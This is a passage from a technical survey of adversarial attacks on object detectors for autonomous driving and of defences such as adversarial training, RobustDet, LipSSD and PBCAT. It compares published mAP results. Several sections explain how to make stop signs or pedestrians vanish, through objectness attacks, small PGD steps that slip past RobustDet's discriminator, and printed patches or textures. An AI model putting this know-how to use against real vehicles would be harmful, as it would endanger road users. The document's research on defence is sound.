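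Chen and colleagues' comparison also casts doubt on an earlier figure. It lists Zhang and Wang's localization-trained detector at 14.6 under a ten-step classification attack, far below the original 23.7. If the lower figure is right, localization attacks are even less useful for training than the first table suggests.

### Objectness and hidden objects

Suppose a version of YOLO with an objectness score gives a stop sign an objectness of 0.9 and a "stop sign" probability of 0.95. The confidence is their product, 0.86. An attacker who reduces the objectness to 0.2 lowers the confidence to 0.19. If the detector discards boxes below 0.25, it no longer reports the sign, although the class probability hasn't changed. An attack on the class probability often raises the probability of another class, which leaves a box with the wrong label. Lowering the objectness score is therefore a more direct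 way to hide an object.

Choi and Tian (2022), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, tested attacks on different parts of YOLO v4's loss. They used KITTI, a set of images recorded from a car, with cars, cyclists and pedestrians as the classes, and a subset of COCO with eight traffic classes, including stop signs and traffic lights. On KITTI, the undefended detector had a clean mAP of 80.1. A ten-step attack with ε = 8 reduced this by 9.6 points when it targeted the classification loss, 10.7 when it targeted localization and 55.8 when it targeted objectness. Attacking the sum of all three losses reduced mAP by 55.5 points, so objectness accounted for nearly all of the damage.

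In SSD, by contrast, an attack on the classification loss alone reduced mAP from 72.1 to 1.5. The difference probably comes from SSD's background class, since an attacker can hide an object by making "background" its most likely class. YOLO26 also lacks an objectness score, so the class scores would be the natural target.

False boxes on empty background may account for part of the 55.8-point drop, so the drop doesn't show that the attack hid most of the objects. The objectness loss also penalizes high scores on background, so an attack can raise it by creating false boxes, and Choi and Tian's example images contain many of them. *ARMOR* (2026), which tests defences for detecting cars in aerial images, separates false boxes from hidden objects by also reporting the detector's average confidence on real objects. This confidence is a better measure of evasion because false boxes elsewhere in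 the image don't affect it.

For the defence, Choi and Tian extended Zhang and Wang's algorithm to three losses. They took one FGSM step on each, with ε = 4, kept the image with the highest total loss and trained on it together with the clean image. They then tested each detector with a ten-step objectness attack at the same budget:

| Training images | mAP on KITTI | mAP on COCO traffic classes |
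|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 28.4 | 22.2 |
| Stronger of classification and localization attacks | 36.1 | 33.3 |
| Attacks on the summed loss | 39.7 | 34.6 |
| Objectness attacks only | 49.4 | 33.3 |
| Strongest of all three | 42.3 | 34.8 |

Training on objectness attacks alone clearly worked best on KITTI, scoring 7 points higher than the full algorithm. On the COCO images, all four kinds of attack training in the table scored within 1.5 points of each other. Choi and Tian suggest that the classification and localization gradients conflict more on KITTI, so that including those attacks does harm, but this is still a guess because it rests on only two datasets.

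Of the founding methods, Choi and Tian's is the most closely related to driving. However, they don't report the defended detectors' mAP on clean images, so we can't tell from their results how many pedestrians or signs a defended detector would miss when it isn't under attack.

### Different filters for clean and attacked images

Zhang and Wang's method uses the same weights for every image. Dong and colleagues suspected that clean and attacked images require different weights. To test this, they trained an adversarially trained detector for a few more steps on one batch of images and measured how its loss changed on another batch. Training on clean images reduced the loss on other clean images but raised it on most attacked ones. Training on attacked images caused a larger increase in loss on most clean images.

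Dong and colleagues also compared the gradients g₁ and g₂ that the two kinds of image produce in each layer, using the ratio g₁ᵀg₂ / |g₂|². A value near zero means learning from one kind hardly affects learning from the other, and a negative value means it interferes. The ratio was negative in some of the first layers and high in many others. A positive ratio normally means an update helps with both kinds of image, although Dong and colleagues interpret the high values as interference too. The loss measurements are therefore stronger evidence of a conflict than the gradients.

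Their detector, RobustDet, is an SSD that changes its filters to suit the image. A small network called a discriminator first estimates whether someone has attacked the image and outputs a set of weights π₁, …, π_M that add up to 1. Each adapted layer stores M versions of its filters and uses their weighted average:

θ = Σᵢ πᵢ θᵢ

Suppose a filter has two versions, and one of its values is 0.5 in the first and −0.3 in the second. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give a combined value of 0.42, while weights of 0.1 and 0.9 give −0.22. Clean and attacked images thus pass through networks with different filter values, so learning from one kind of image should interfere less with learning from the other. An extended version of the method also trains the features so that a second network can reconstruct the clean image from them, even when the input has been attacked.

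In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, the loss of accuracy was unavoidable because a classifier could not distinguish attacked examples from clean ones. That argument does not apply if a discriminator can reliably distinguish them, and the reported results seemed to confirm this. On PASCAL VOC, RobustDet scored 75.4 mAP on clean images, only 2.1 points below an ordinary SSD, and 41.5 under a classification attack that reduced the ordinary detector to 1.8. On COCO, clean mAP fell from 42.0 to 36.7, and mAP under attack rose from 0.4 to 20.6.

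Dong and colleagues also found that the boxes from Zhang and Wang's detector had a typical confidence of about 0.7 on clean images, compared with 0.95 for RobustDet. This could matter in a car even when mAP looks acceptable, because average precision depends only on the order of the confidence values, while a car's software discards boxes below a fixed threshold. A general drop in confidence could push the boxes for faint objects below that threshold unless engineers reset it after training.

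The design depends on the discriminator, because an attacker who makes an attacked image look clean to it gets the filters least prepared for the attack. Dong and colleagues anticipated this and added a training term that keeps the discriminator's outputs for clean and attacked images apart. Without the term, mAP under the classification attack was 4.2 points lower. The protection was still inadequate, because RobustDet's mAP fell to 0.7 when Li and colleagues repeated the attack with smaller steps. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still uses the original scores to rank RobustDet above the methods of Zhang and Wang and of Chen, Kung and Chen.

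### Adversarial images that raise clean accuracy

In *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2021) instead used adversarial images as extra training data to improve detection on ordinary images. Their method, Det-AdvProp, relies on batch normalization, a common type of layer that rescales features using their mean and variance over a batch of images. Attacked images have different feature statistics from clean ones, so mixing the two can spoil the rescaling for both.

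Det-AdvProp therefore keeps two sets of statistics during training. Like Zhang and Wang, it attacks each image with one step per loss and keeps the stronger result, but its budget is usually only ε = 1. The network processes the clean image with the main statistics and the attacked image with the auxiliary ones, and the weights update on the sum of the losses on the two images. Engineers discard the auxiliary statistics after training, so the finished detector is no larger or slower than an ordinary one.

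Chen, Xie and colleagues tested Det-AdvProp on six sizes of EfficientDet, a family of one-stage detectors from Google. On COCO, with mAP averaged over ten IoU thresholds, it improved all six by between 0.3 and 0.8 points. The headline gain of 1.1 points came from combining it with AutoAugment, an automatically chosen set of image transformations such as rotations. Because Det-AdvProp takes about three times as much computation as ordinary training, they also trained two of the ordinary detectors for three times as long. Against these, its advantage shrank to 0.2 and 0.6 points. Most of the improvement was on large and medium-sized objects, and two of the six detectors lost 0.6 points each on small ones.

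At ε = 1, plain adversarial training with Zhang and Wang's method reduced the clean mAP of a mid-sized EfficientDet from 46.8 to 45.3, while Det-AdvProp raised it to 47.6. Training on adversarial images therefore need not reduce clean accuracy if the attack is weak and the training keeps separate statistics for clean and adversarial images. Det-AdvProp also trains on clean images, which Zhang and Wang's method does not, so the separate statistics may not explain all of the difference between the two results.

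None of this shows that the detector resists attacks, because Chen, Xie and colleagues did not attack the finished detectors. They measured robustness as accuracy on photographs from another dataset and on images with noise, blur, snow and similar corruptions. Det-AdvProp alone raised accuracy on the corrupted images by up to 2.7 points, but unlike attacks, these corruptions are not designed to defeat a particular detector. The finished network also uses the clean statistics, which were computed without attacked images. Its weights were trained partly on attacked images and may give some protection at ε = 1, but there is little reason to expect much at ε = 8.

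### Training cost

In ordinary training, each update takes one backward pass, the computation that gives the gradient. Zhang and Wang's published algorithm takes three, one for each of its two attacks and one for the weights, plus extra forward passes to compare the resulting images. For ten PGD steps per loss, Chen, Kung and Chen count 23 backward passes per update: 20 to build the two images, 2 to choose between them and 1 for the weights.

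"Free" adversarial training reduces the computation needed for adversarial training. The backward pass that computes gradients for the weights can also compute them for the pixels with little extra computation. Free training uses each batch several times in a row and carries the perturbation over from one use to the next, so the attack builds up over several steps while the weights are learning. If each batch is used four times, the program goes through the dataset only a quarter as many times, which keeps the total number of updates the same.

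The class-wise version needs two backward passes per update because it uses different losses to compute the attack and to update the weights. On four graphics cards, it ran 3.19 times as fast as the ten-step version of Zhang and Wang's method. This is a much smaller gain than the ratio of 23 passes to 2, so pass counts are only a rough guide to training time. Li and colleagues also used four repetitions and report robustness comparable to that of full PGD training, which took 20 times as long. For detectors of this size, the computation required is therefore a smaller obstacle than the loss of accuracy on clean images.

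### Comparing the reported results

Some published comparisons exaggerate the differences between methods. Dong and colleagues calculated the clean loss of Zhang and Wang's method as 29.5 points by subtracting its score of 48.0 from their own SSD's 77.5. Zhang and Wang's undefended detector scored 72.1, so their method lowered the clean score by 24.1 points.

The network's design also affects how much adversarial training reduces accuracy on clean images. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, retrained SSD with Zhang and Wang's method. The clean mAP was 46.6 with batch normalization, as in the original method, and 64.1 without it, compared with 78.7 for an ordinary SSD. The version without batch normalization was also more robust, with an mAP of 33.1 compared with 21.9 under an attack designed to make objects vanish. Batch normalization may therefore cause a large part of the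 original method's drop in clean accuracy.

However, that experiment used a different kind of budget, which limits the square root of the sum of squared changes, with pixel values between 0 and 1. If an attacker spread the training budget of 1 evenly over a colour image of 300 × 300 pixels, each value would change by only about half a level out of 255. The remaining loss of 14.6 points on clean images therefore does not indicate how large the loss would be at ε = 8.

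The table below gives each method's figures as changes from the undefended detector in the same paper. The attacks target the classification loss on PASCAL VOC and the objectness loss on KITTI. Only the first two rows are roughly comparable, and even they differ in how the detectors started training. A dagger (†) marks figures that are not comparable with those rows because the dataset, detector or budget differs. RobustDet's figures have a dagger because its robustness disappeared under a stronger attack.

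| Method and test | Training attack | Budget ε | Change in clean mAP | Change in mAP under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Wang's multi-loss training (SSD, PASCAL VOC) | One step on the classification or localization loss, whichever gives the higher total | 8 | −24.1 | +27.6 |
| Class-wise training (SSD, PASCAL VOC) | Capped and class-balanced loss, with each batch used four times | 8 | −23.9 | +21.2 |
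| Objectness-aware training (YOLO v4, KITTI) | One step on one of three losses, whichever gives the highest total | 4 † | Not reported | +13.8 † |
| RobustDet (SSD, PASCAL VOC) | 20 PGD steps, with separate filters | 8 | −2.1 † | +39.7 † |
| Det-AdvProp (EfficientDet-D3, COCO) | One step on one of two losses, with separate statistics | 1 † | +0.8 † | Not tested |

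## Later benchmark tests of robust detectors

The developers of the early methods mostly chose their own test attacks. Li and colleagues later tested three of these methods against the same set of stronger attacks. One gave no protection, and the other two did no better than plain adversarial training.

### Smaller attack steps

Earlier tests used FGSM, or PGD with a step size α equal to the budget ε. If both are 8, a pixel that starts at 120 can only move between 112, 120 and 128, so the attack cannot change it by a smaller amount. With α = 2, the pixel can also end at 122 or 124. Li and colleagues tried four step sizes, found that ε/4 did the most damage, and ran PGD for 20 steps at that size. One version of their attack raised the classification loss, another the localization loss, and a third the class-balanced sum of the two.

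These are the resulting mAP scores for SSD on PASCAL VOC, with ε = 8 and an IoU threshold of 0.5:

| Training | Clean | Classification attack | Localization attack | Class-balanced attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| Plain adversarial training on the summed loss | 54.8 | 20.7 | 37.7 | 20.3 |
| Zhang and Wang's multi-loss training | 55.3 | 19.6 | 38.1 | 19.6 |
| Class-wise training | 54.2 | 21.0 | 38.5 | 20.4 |
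| RobustDet | 75.4 | 0.7 | 3.9 | 1.0 |

RobustDet's discriminator recognised only large changes, so several small steps got past it and left the detector no more robust than an ordinary one.

Li and colleagues conclude that all three methods had given "a false sense of security". That is fair for RobustDet but too harsh for the other two, which still raise mAP under the classification attack from about 1 to about 20. These two did, however, lose their advantage over plain adversarial training. All three remaining methods also lower clean mAP by more than 20 points.

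### Starting from a robust backbone

Developers usually pre-train a detector's backbone to classify ImageNet photographs, then train the whole detector on a smaller set of images with boxes. The early methods introduced attacks only in the second stage. PASCAL VOC has 16,551 training images, which is few for adversarial training. Li and colleagues therefore used attacks in both stages:

1. Start from a backbone that has already gone through adversarial training on ImageNet. Several are free to download.
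2. Train the whole detector with "free" adversarial training on the summed loss, but update the backbone at a tenth of the usual learning rate.

For Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC, this raised clean mAP from 58.5 to 69.7 and mAP under the classification attack from 19.0 to 32.2. An ordinary Faster R-CNN scored 80.4 on clean images, so the gap in clean mAP shrank from 21.9 points to 10.7. SSD improved less, from 54.8 to 58.2 on clean images and from 20.7 to 25.2 under attack.

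Most of the robustness came from the pre-training. A detector with its backbone frozen after ImageNet pre-training still scored 30.0 under attack, while one that updated the backbone at the full learning rate scored 21.2, presumably because the updates overwrote what the backbone had learned. Training ten times as long from an ordinary backbone did not close the gap.

The number of times that free training reuses each batch also shifts the balance between clean and robust accuracy:

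| Uses of each batch | Clean mAP | mAP under classification attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.7 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 69.7 | 32.2 |
| 6 | 64.7 | 31.1 |

With two uses, Faster R-CNN loses only 4.7 points on clean images and is still more robust than with any of the early methods, which scored between 18 and 19 on the same detector. *PBCAT* (2025), a method of training detectors against patch attacks, builds on this recipe and describes the recipe's robustness to small per-pixel changes as the recent state of the art.

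Li and colleagues also tested the recipe on COCO with ε = 4 and reported the scores by object size, with the usual 32 × 32 limit for small objects. The figures for Faster R-CNN, averaged over ten IoU thresholds, are:

| | Small | Medium | Large | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, clean images | 24.3 | 44.1 | 52.6 | 40.5 |
| Robust recipe, clean images | 15.0 | 32.4 | 40.7 | 29.9 |
| Share of the clean score lost | 38% | 27% | 23% | 26% |
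| Robust recipe, classification attack | 5.6 | 14.9 | 22.2 | 14.8 |

Under attack, the robust detector loses the fewest points on small objects, but the largest share of its clean score. It keeps 37% of that score on small objects and 55% on large ones. The two other detectors in the test also lost the largest share on small objects. Looser boxes may explain part of this, since an error of a few pixels matters more for a small box, so we can't tell from the table how many small objects the detector stops finding altogether.

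The backbone mattered much more than the rest of the detector. A two-stage detector, a one-stage detector and a transformer, which uses attention to relate distant parts of an image, all had ResNet-50 backbones and scored between 25 and 28 under the classification attack at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Replacing ResNet-50 with the newer ConvNeXt-T raised Faster R-CNN's score from 25.5 to 32.4 under attack and from 49.3 to 55.4 on clean images. When Li and colleagues moved some computation from the later parts of the detector to the backbone, both scores rose by about another point with no loss of speed.

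Attacks also transfer more easily between detectors that share a backbone. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* reports the same pattern on BDD100K, a set of driving images. An attack built on Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 cut the mAP of a different detector with that backbone from 28.7 to 2.2, but cut the mAP of a Faster R-CNN with a transformer backbone only from 31.8 to 17.0. A carmaker that uses a public robust backbone may therefore make transfer attacks easier, because the attacker can download the same backbone.

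### A common benchmark for attacks

Winter and colleagues compared attacks and training sets under the same conditions. They took seven detectors trained on COCO: YOLO v3, YOLOX, Faster R-CNN, FCOS, DETR, Mask R-CNN and DINO. They then tested them on PASCAL VOC with four attacks:

- OSFD distorts the features inside the network. Objects may vanish or change class, and false boxes may appear.
- EBAD changes the labels of objects. It combines several surrogate detectors and adjusts their influence by querying a victim detector.
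- CAA also changes labels, and takes into account which objects usually appear together.
- Phantom Sponges adds the same pattern to every image to create false boxes.

The benchmark excludes patches, because no per-pixel limit suits them, and physical attacks, because they are hard to repeat exactly. It also has no attack designed only to hide objects, because Winter and colleagues found no recent one with public code. OSFD is the closest substitute.

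The attacks' stated perturbation budgets are not comparable. In EBAD, ε limits the total change to a pixel, while in CAA it limits each step, so with ε = 30 CAA's largest pixel change averaged 56 across images. OSFD changed no pixel by more than 7, yet its images scored higher on a standard measure of perceived difference than EBAD's with ε = 10.

Two extra metrics are meant to separate localization errors from classification errors. AP_loc is average precision with all classes merged into one, so a wrong label does not lower it. The classification success ratio (CSR) is the share of real objects that the detector finds and labels correctly. Under an EBAD attack with ε = 30, YOLO v3's AP_loc fell from 79.6 to 64.1 and its CSR from 85.8 to 42.0, which means the detector still found most objects but often mislabeled them.

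OSFD reduced AP_loc to 5.2 and CSR to 25.6. The detector could still label a quarter of the objects correctly with a localization score near zero, probably because confident false boxes lower AP_loc but don't affect CSR. The two metrics don't fully separate localization from classification, because a missed object lowers both. Neither metric gives the share of objects left without any box, which would be the most useful figure for evasion.

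### Transformer detectors

Winter and colleagues conclude that current attacks transfer poorly to transformer detectors. Here are the relative drops in mAP for the five detectors that played no part in building these two attacks on YOLO v3:

| Target detector | Clean mAP | Drop under OSFD | Drop under EBAD (ε = 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS (convolutional) | 78.9 | 92.6% | 39.0% |
| YOLOX (convolutional) | 87.5 | 84.3% | 12.1% |
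| DETR (transformer, convolutional backbone) | 80.3 | 89.5% | 53.9% |
| Mask R-CNN (transformer backbone) | 86.9 | 85.5% | 17.1% |
| DINO (transformer throughout) | 89.6 | 27.3% | 4.5% |

The conclusion holds only for DINO. DETR is also a transformer detector, but the OSFD attack removed most of its accuracy. DINO was the most accurate of the seven detectors and had a large backbone, so something other than transformers may explain its resistance.

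DINO is also vulnerable to an attacker who has its weights. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) reports that an attack on the attention mechanism, with a budget of about 8, reduced DINO's mAP on COCO from 56.8 to 1.4. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024) reports that PGD cut a DETR model's score to 7.0 on COCO and 3.4 on the driving images of KITTI.

Some direct attacks, however, weaken when the image is resized. Winter and colleagues tested AFOG, an earlier attack on DETR, which reduced mAP to 13.2 at the resolution the detector used. When they resized the attacked images to their original dimensions, mAP recovered to 66.6. A car's software may also resize camera images, but an attacker who knows this can account for it when building the attack.

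### Training on a mix of attacks

To test defences, Winter and colleagues fine-tuned YOLO v3 and Faster R-CNN on attacked PASCAL VOC images. The first two columns of figures below show the clean mAP lost compared with fine-tuning on clean images, and the last two show YOLO v3's mAP under attack:

| Fine-tuning images | Clean loss, YOLO v3 | Clean loss, Faster R-CNN | Under OSFD | Under EBAD (ε = 50) |
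|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 0 | 0 | 8.3 | 28.1 |
| Phantom Sponges | 1.7 | 2.3 | 27.3 | 36.2 |
| EBAD, ε = 10 | 0.4 | 3.7 | 36.9 | 39.3 |
| EBAD, ε = 50 | 7.1 | 5.5 | 49.4 | 66.0 |
| CAA, ε = 30 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 53.0 | 60.6 |
| OSFD | 2.3 | 5.9 | 69.1 | 53.5 |
| 50% OSFD, 50% CAA | 3.6 | 5.8 | 67.2 | 59.5 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% CAA | 2.7 | 5.9 | 68.2 | 58.4 |
| 33% OSFD, 33% CAA, 34% clean | 4.1 | 4.4 | 65.9 | 59.0 |
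| 25% OSFD, 75% EBAD (ε = 50) | 5.0 | 8.0 | 65.5 | 66.2 |
| 50% OSFD, 50% EBAD (ε = 50) | 3.9 | 6.9 | 67.2 | 65.2 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD (ε = 50) | 2.8 | 6.1 | 68.9 | 64.8 |

Mixing strong attacks with different aims worked best. Compared with training on OSFD alone, replacing a quarter of the images with EBAD ones raised YOLO v3's score under EBAD by 11.3 points. Its score fell by only 0.2 points under OSFD and 0.5 on clean images. Faster R-CNN gained 10.6 points under EBAD from the same change.

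These robust scores are probably far too high. Min-max training generates new attacks against the current weights at every update, but Winter and colleagues prepared their attacked images in advance, and they appear to have tested the defended detectors on images built to fool the original ones. Mądry and colleagues' transfer results showed that such images are a weak test. The YOLO v3 results also suggest a problem, because fine-tuning on clean images alone raised the score under EBAD with ε = 10 from 22.0 to 48.7. Winter and colleagues attributed this to a closer match between training and test images, but clean mAP stayed at 75.8. It seems more likely that the attacks worked less well because the weights had changed.

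They also recommend training only on attacked images, because adding clean ones recovered little clean accuracy and greatly reduced robustness. That was true of YOLO v3, but its clean scores were erratic. Its clean mAP was 71.8 when half of the training images were clean and half were OSFD, lower than the 73.5 it reached with no clean images, so differences of a point or two between mixes may be chance. Faster R-CNN's results were more regular. Making half of its OSFD training set clean raised clean mAP by 2.1 points and lowered mAP under OSFD by 4.1. That could be worthwhile for a car that almost never encounters an attacked image.

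### Limiting how fast the output can change

Lébé and colleagues tried to make SSD robust without training it on attacks. Their detector, LipSSD, limits the network's Lipschitz constant, which is the most that the network can enlarge a difference between two inputs. The constants of successive layers multiply, so ten layers that each double a difference can enlarge it 1,024 times. A layer with a constant of at most 1 can't enlarge a difference, and LipSSD adjusts its weights so that nearly every layer meets this limit without shrinking the signal too much. The part that predicts box coordinates stays unconstrained. A looser version, SLipSSD, allows a larger constant to improve accuracy on clean images.

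LipSSD scored 56.6 on clean PASCAL VOC images and SLipSSD 65.1, both well below an ordinary SSD. Lébé and colleagues then compared SLipSSD with Zhang and Wang's adversarial training, and combined the two. The attacks had a budget of 5 on the square root of the summed squared changes, or about 2.5 levels per value if spread evenly:

| SSD version | Clean | Classification attack | Vanishing attack | Mislabeling attack |
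|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| SLipSSD | 65.1 | 2.7 | 7.3 | 13.6 |
| Adversarial training | 64.1 | 16.8 | 33.1 | 38.4 |
| Both | 61.2 | 13.2 | 34.7 | 53.7 |

Adversarial training protected the detector much better than SLipSSD did, at almost the same clean accuracy. Combining the two added 15.3 points under the mislabeling attack but only 1.6 under the vanishing attack, and lowered accuracy on clean images by another 2.9 points. The combination is therefore hardly worth using to keep a stop sign visible to the detector.

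The results on KITTI look better. SLipSSD scored 80.0 on clean images and the ordinary SSD 79.8, so the constraint did not measurably reduce the clean score. Under a vanishing attack with a budget of 1, SLipSSD scored 76.3 and the ordinary detector 32.7. But the images were 1,024 pixels square, and a budget of 1 spread evenly over all their pixel values changes each by about a seventh of a level. An attacker allowed 8 levels per value would have a budget of about 56. At a budget of 3, SLipSSD already fell to 43.2, though the stricter LipSSD still scored 64.9. Lébé and colleagues did not train an SSD adversarially on KITTI, so we don't know which approach would do better on driving images.

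### What mAP can say about driving

On a test set with three classes of 100 objects each, a detector that returns no false boxes loses 3.3 points of mAP if it misses ten more pedestrians, whether they are crossing in front of the car or standing on a pavement 80 metres away. The loss is the same if it misses ten more parked cars instead.

mAP still carries some information about safety. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) tested 16 lidar detectors with the same driving software, each on 36 routes in the CARLA simulator. The correlation between average precision and the number of collisions had an absolute value of 0.90. Giving nearby objects more weight raised this to 0.96.

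*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a weaker correlation of 0.70 between mAP and simulated collision rates. Squared, this suggests that mAP accounts for about half of the variation in collision rates between detectors. The correlation was 0.93 for a score that also checks whether the predicted box covers the object as seen from the car and is no further away than the object.

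Neither study included attacks or adversarially trained detectors. The 16 lidar detectors also included half-trained versions, and collisions are easier to predict when some detectors are much worse than others. A difference of three points between two good detectors may be a poor guide to which will collide less, particularly if adversarial training has moved the errors from one kind of object to another.

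Driving safety can improve even when a standard detection score gets worse. Liao and colleagues retrained SparseDrive, a network that plans a path from camera images, with a loss that gives more weight to the side of an object nearest the car. On recorded drives, its detection score fell from 52.4 to 51.5, but the share of planned paths that led to a collision also fell, from 0.111% to 0.078%.

Several alternative scores account for how dangerous a miss is. *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) reports recall separately for objects at different levels of collision risk. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) weights each object by its effect on the driving task, and *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) penalizes misses in zones where a collision is possible. The three benchmarks of robust detectors above use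 none of these scores.

Of these benchmark tests, the breakdown by object size from Li and colleagues comes closest to measuring the effect on driving safety. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide counts as small beyond about 29 metres. A car that needs 15 metres to stop at 30 mph needs about 60 metres at 60 mph, so on a fast road the detector has to find pedestrians while they still count as small. On small objects, the robust detector lost 38% of its clean score. But COCO's small objects include books and birds, so the loss for distant pedestrians could be quite different.

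## Tests against printed patches and textures

The benchmark attacks in the previous section changed every pixel slightly. Someone who wants to hide a stop sign or a pedestrian from a passing car is more likely to use a sticker or a printed shirt, which changes a small part of the image a lot. Training on slight changes gives some protection against these attacks, but not reliably, so researchers have also developed methods that train on patches.

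### Small changes everywhere, or a large change in one place

Let G be the total size of the loss gradients over all pixels. By the same approximation as in the FGSM example, an attack on the whole image with ε = 8 can raise the loss by about 8G. A patch can move a mid-grey pixel by about 127 levels, so if the pixels under the patch account for a share s of G, it can raise the loss by about 127sG. The patch can therefore raise the loss more when s exceeds 8/127, or about 6%. A sticker on a stop sign may cover less than 1% of the image and still reach that share, because the network's recognition of the sign depends heavily on those pixels.

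Training on small changes at every pixel (pixel-level training) reduces G, which also weakens patches. But the remaining sensitivity can still concentrate in one place, and the estimate above may not hold for changes as large as those a patch makes.

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested pixel-trained classifiers on 40 images of stop signs with simulated stickers added. Under the stronger attacks, even the best classifier recognised fewer than half of the signs. On faces, the training did work against pixel attacks, with one network still right 75.5% of the time under PGD with ε = 8. But adversarial eyeglass frames covering 6.5% of the image reduced the accuracy of every pixel-trained network to below 40%.

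Training against one kind of change can make a network more vulnerable to another, as Tramèr and Boneh found in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019). They proved that, in a simple statistical model, a classifier must give up some robustness to one kind of change to gain robustness to another. When they trained a classifier of handwritten digits against three kinds of pixel change at once, its robust accuracy was only about 50%. Their proof is a reason to test each kind of attack separately, though it doesn't deal with patches.

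### Moving the inner step into a patch

Patch-based training keeps the min-max objective and changes what the attacker may do:

min over θ of E [ max over δ of L(θ, x + M ⊙ δ, y) ]

M is a mask that equals 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and δ may now be large. PGD can still optimize the pattern, but the training program must also select its location.

To create training examples, Wu and colleagues slid a grey rectangle over each image, kept the position with the highest loss and ran PGD inside it. A 7 × 7 rectangle fits into their 32 × 32 images in 676 positions, so they also tried a faster version that checks only the 10 positions with the largest gradients. Against the stop-sign stickers, training with the full search gave over 90% accuracy and the faster version about 85%. The adversarially trained classifier still recognised all 40 clean stop signs, but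 its accuracy over all sign types was about 95%, compared with 98.7% for the ordinary classifier. The attacks were adaptive but digital, with no printing and no change of viewpoint.

Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, applied patch-based training to a detector. A printed patch can't change from frame to frame, so they trained against patterns that work on many images at once. Finding the best such pattern after every weight update would take too long, so they kept ten patches. For each training image, they adjusted a copy of one patch for three steps against the current weights, trained the detector on the result, and moved the stored patch a quarter of the way towards the adjusted copy.

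The test used YOLO v3, trained to find traffic lights, and a patch covering 0.45% of the image. The best version raised mAP under attack from 9 to 38, and clean mAP stayed at 41. Most of the damage to the ordinary detector seems to have come from false traffic lights, because its recall fell only from 47% to 37% under attack. The best version's recall was 42% under attack and 45% on clean images. Its clean recall was two points lower than the ordinary detector's, so it may have missed slightly more real lights even though clean mAP was the same.

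### PBCAT: patches combined with small global changes

A street scene contains many objects, and searching for the worst patch position on each one is expensive. By the count in *PBCAT*, the method of Wu and colleagues would need one pass through the network for every candidate position and every PGD step, for each object. With 10 positions, 30 steps and seven objects, that is 280 passes per update. PBCAT needs one. Its training images are made as follows:

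1. Give each object a 50% chance of receiving a square patch, placed at random near the centre of its box. The patch's side is 28% of the box's diagonal. On a pedestrian box of 60 × 160 pixels, that is about 48 pixels, so the patch covers about a quarter of the box.
2. Divide the patch into 64 small squares and keep the 32 with the largest average gradients.
3. Change the pixels in those squares by up to 64 levels, and every pixel in the image by up to 4.

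Without random placement, a detector could learn to work out the box's position from the patch. PBCAT also uses "free" training and the adversarially pre-trained backbone from the recipe of Li, Chen and Hu. Training Faster R-CNN with PBCAT took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for that recipe alone.

The main tests used three attacks that hide people, none of which had appeared in training. AdvPatch puts a square patch on people in the Inria photographs. AdvTexture and AdvCaT cover the clothes of a computer-generated figure, AdvCaT with a camouflage pattern. All three were adaptive, with full access to the defended detector. These are the average precisions for Faster R-CNN at an IoU threshold of 0.5:

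| Defence | Clean, Inria | AdvPatch | Clean, synthetic | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 86.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Jedi (masks suspicious areas) | 92.3 | 64.4 | 88.1 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| FNC (limits large feature values) | 96.8 | 53.0 | 81.9 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| Zhang and Wang's multi-loss training | 92.3 | 54.6 | 89.4 | 1.4 | 34.5 |
| Li, Chen and Hu's recipe | 95.9 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
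| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 92.5 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

PBCAT beat the next-best defence by 13.2 points against AdvPatch, 29.7 against AdvTexture and 16.8 against AdvCaT. None of the ten defences without adversarial training scored above 6.0 against either texture. Pixel-level training did much better against the textures, although it wasn't designed for such attacks. Differences of a few points may not be meaningful, because what appears to be the same PBCAT detector has a different score against AdvTexture, 63.3, in the paper's ablation tests.

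On two other detectors, pixel-level robustness carried over much less consistently:

| Detector and training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS, ordinary | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| FCOS, pixel-level | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
| FCOS, PBCAT | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 |
| DN-DETR, ordinary | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| DN-DETR, pixel-level | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| DN-DETR, PBCAT | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |

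Pixel-level training made FCOS considerably weaker against AdvPatch but stronger against textures. It had the opposite effects on DN-DETR, a transformer detector. A developer therefore can't infer resistance to patches from a score against small pixel changes, even when the training recipe is the same. PBCAT's gains were also uneven. Against AdvPatch, FCOS trained with PBCAT scored only 4.1 points higher than the ordinary version.

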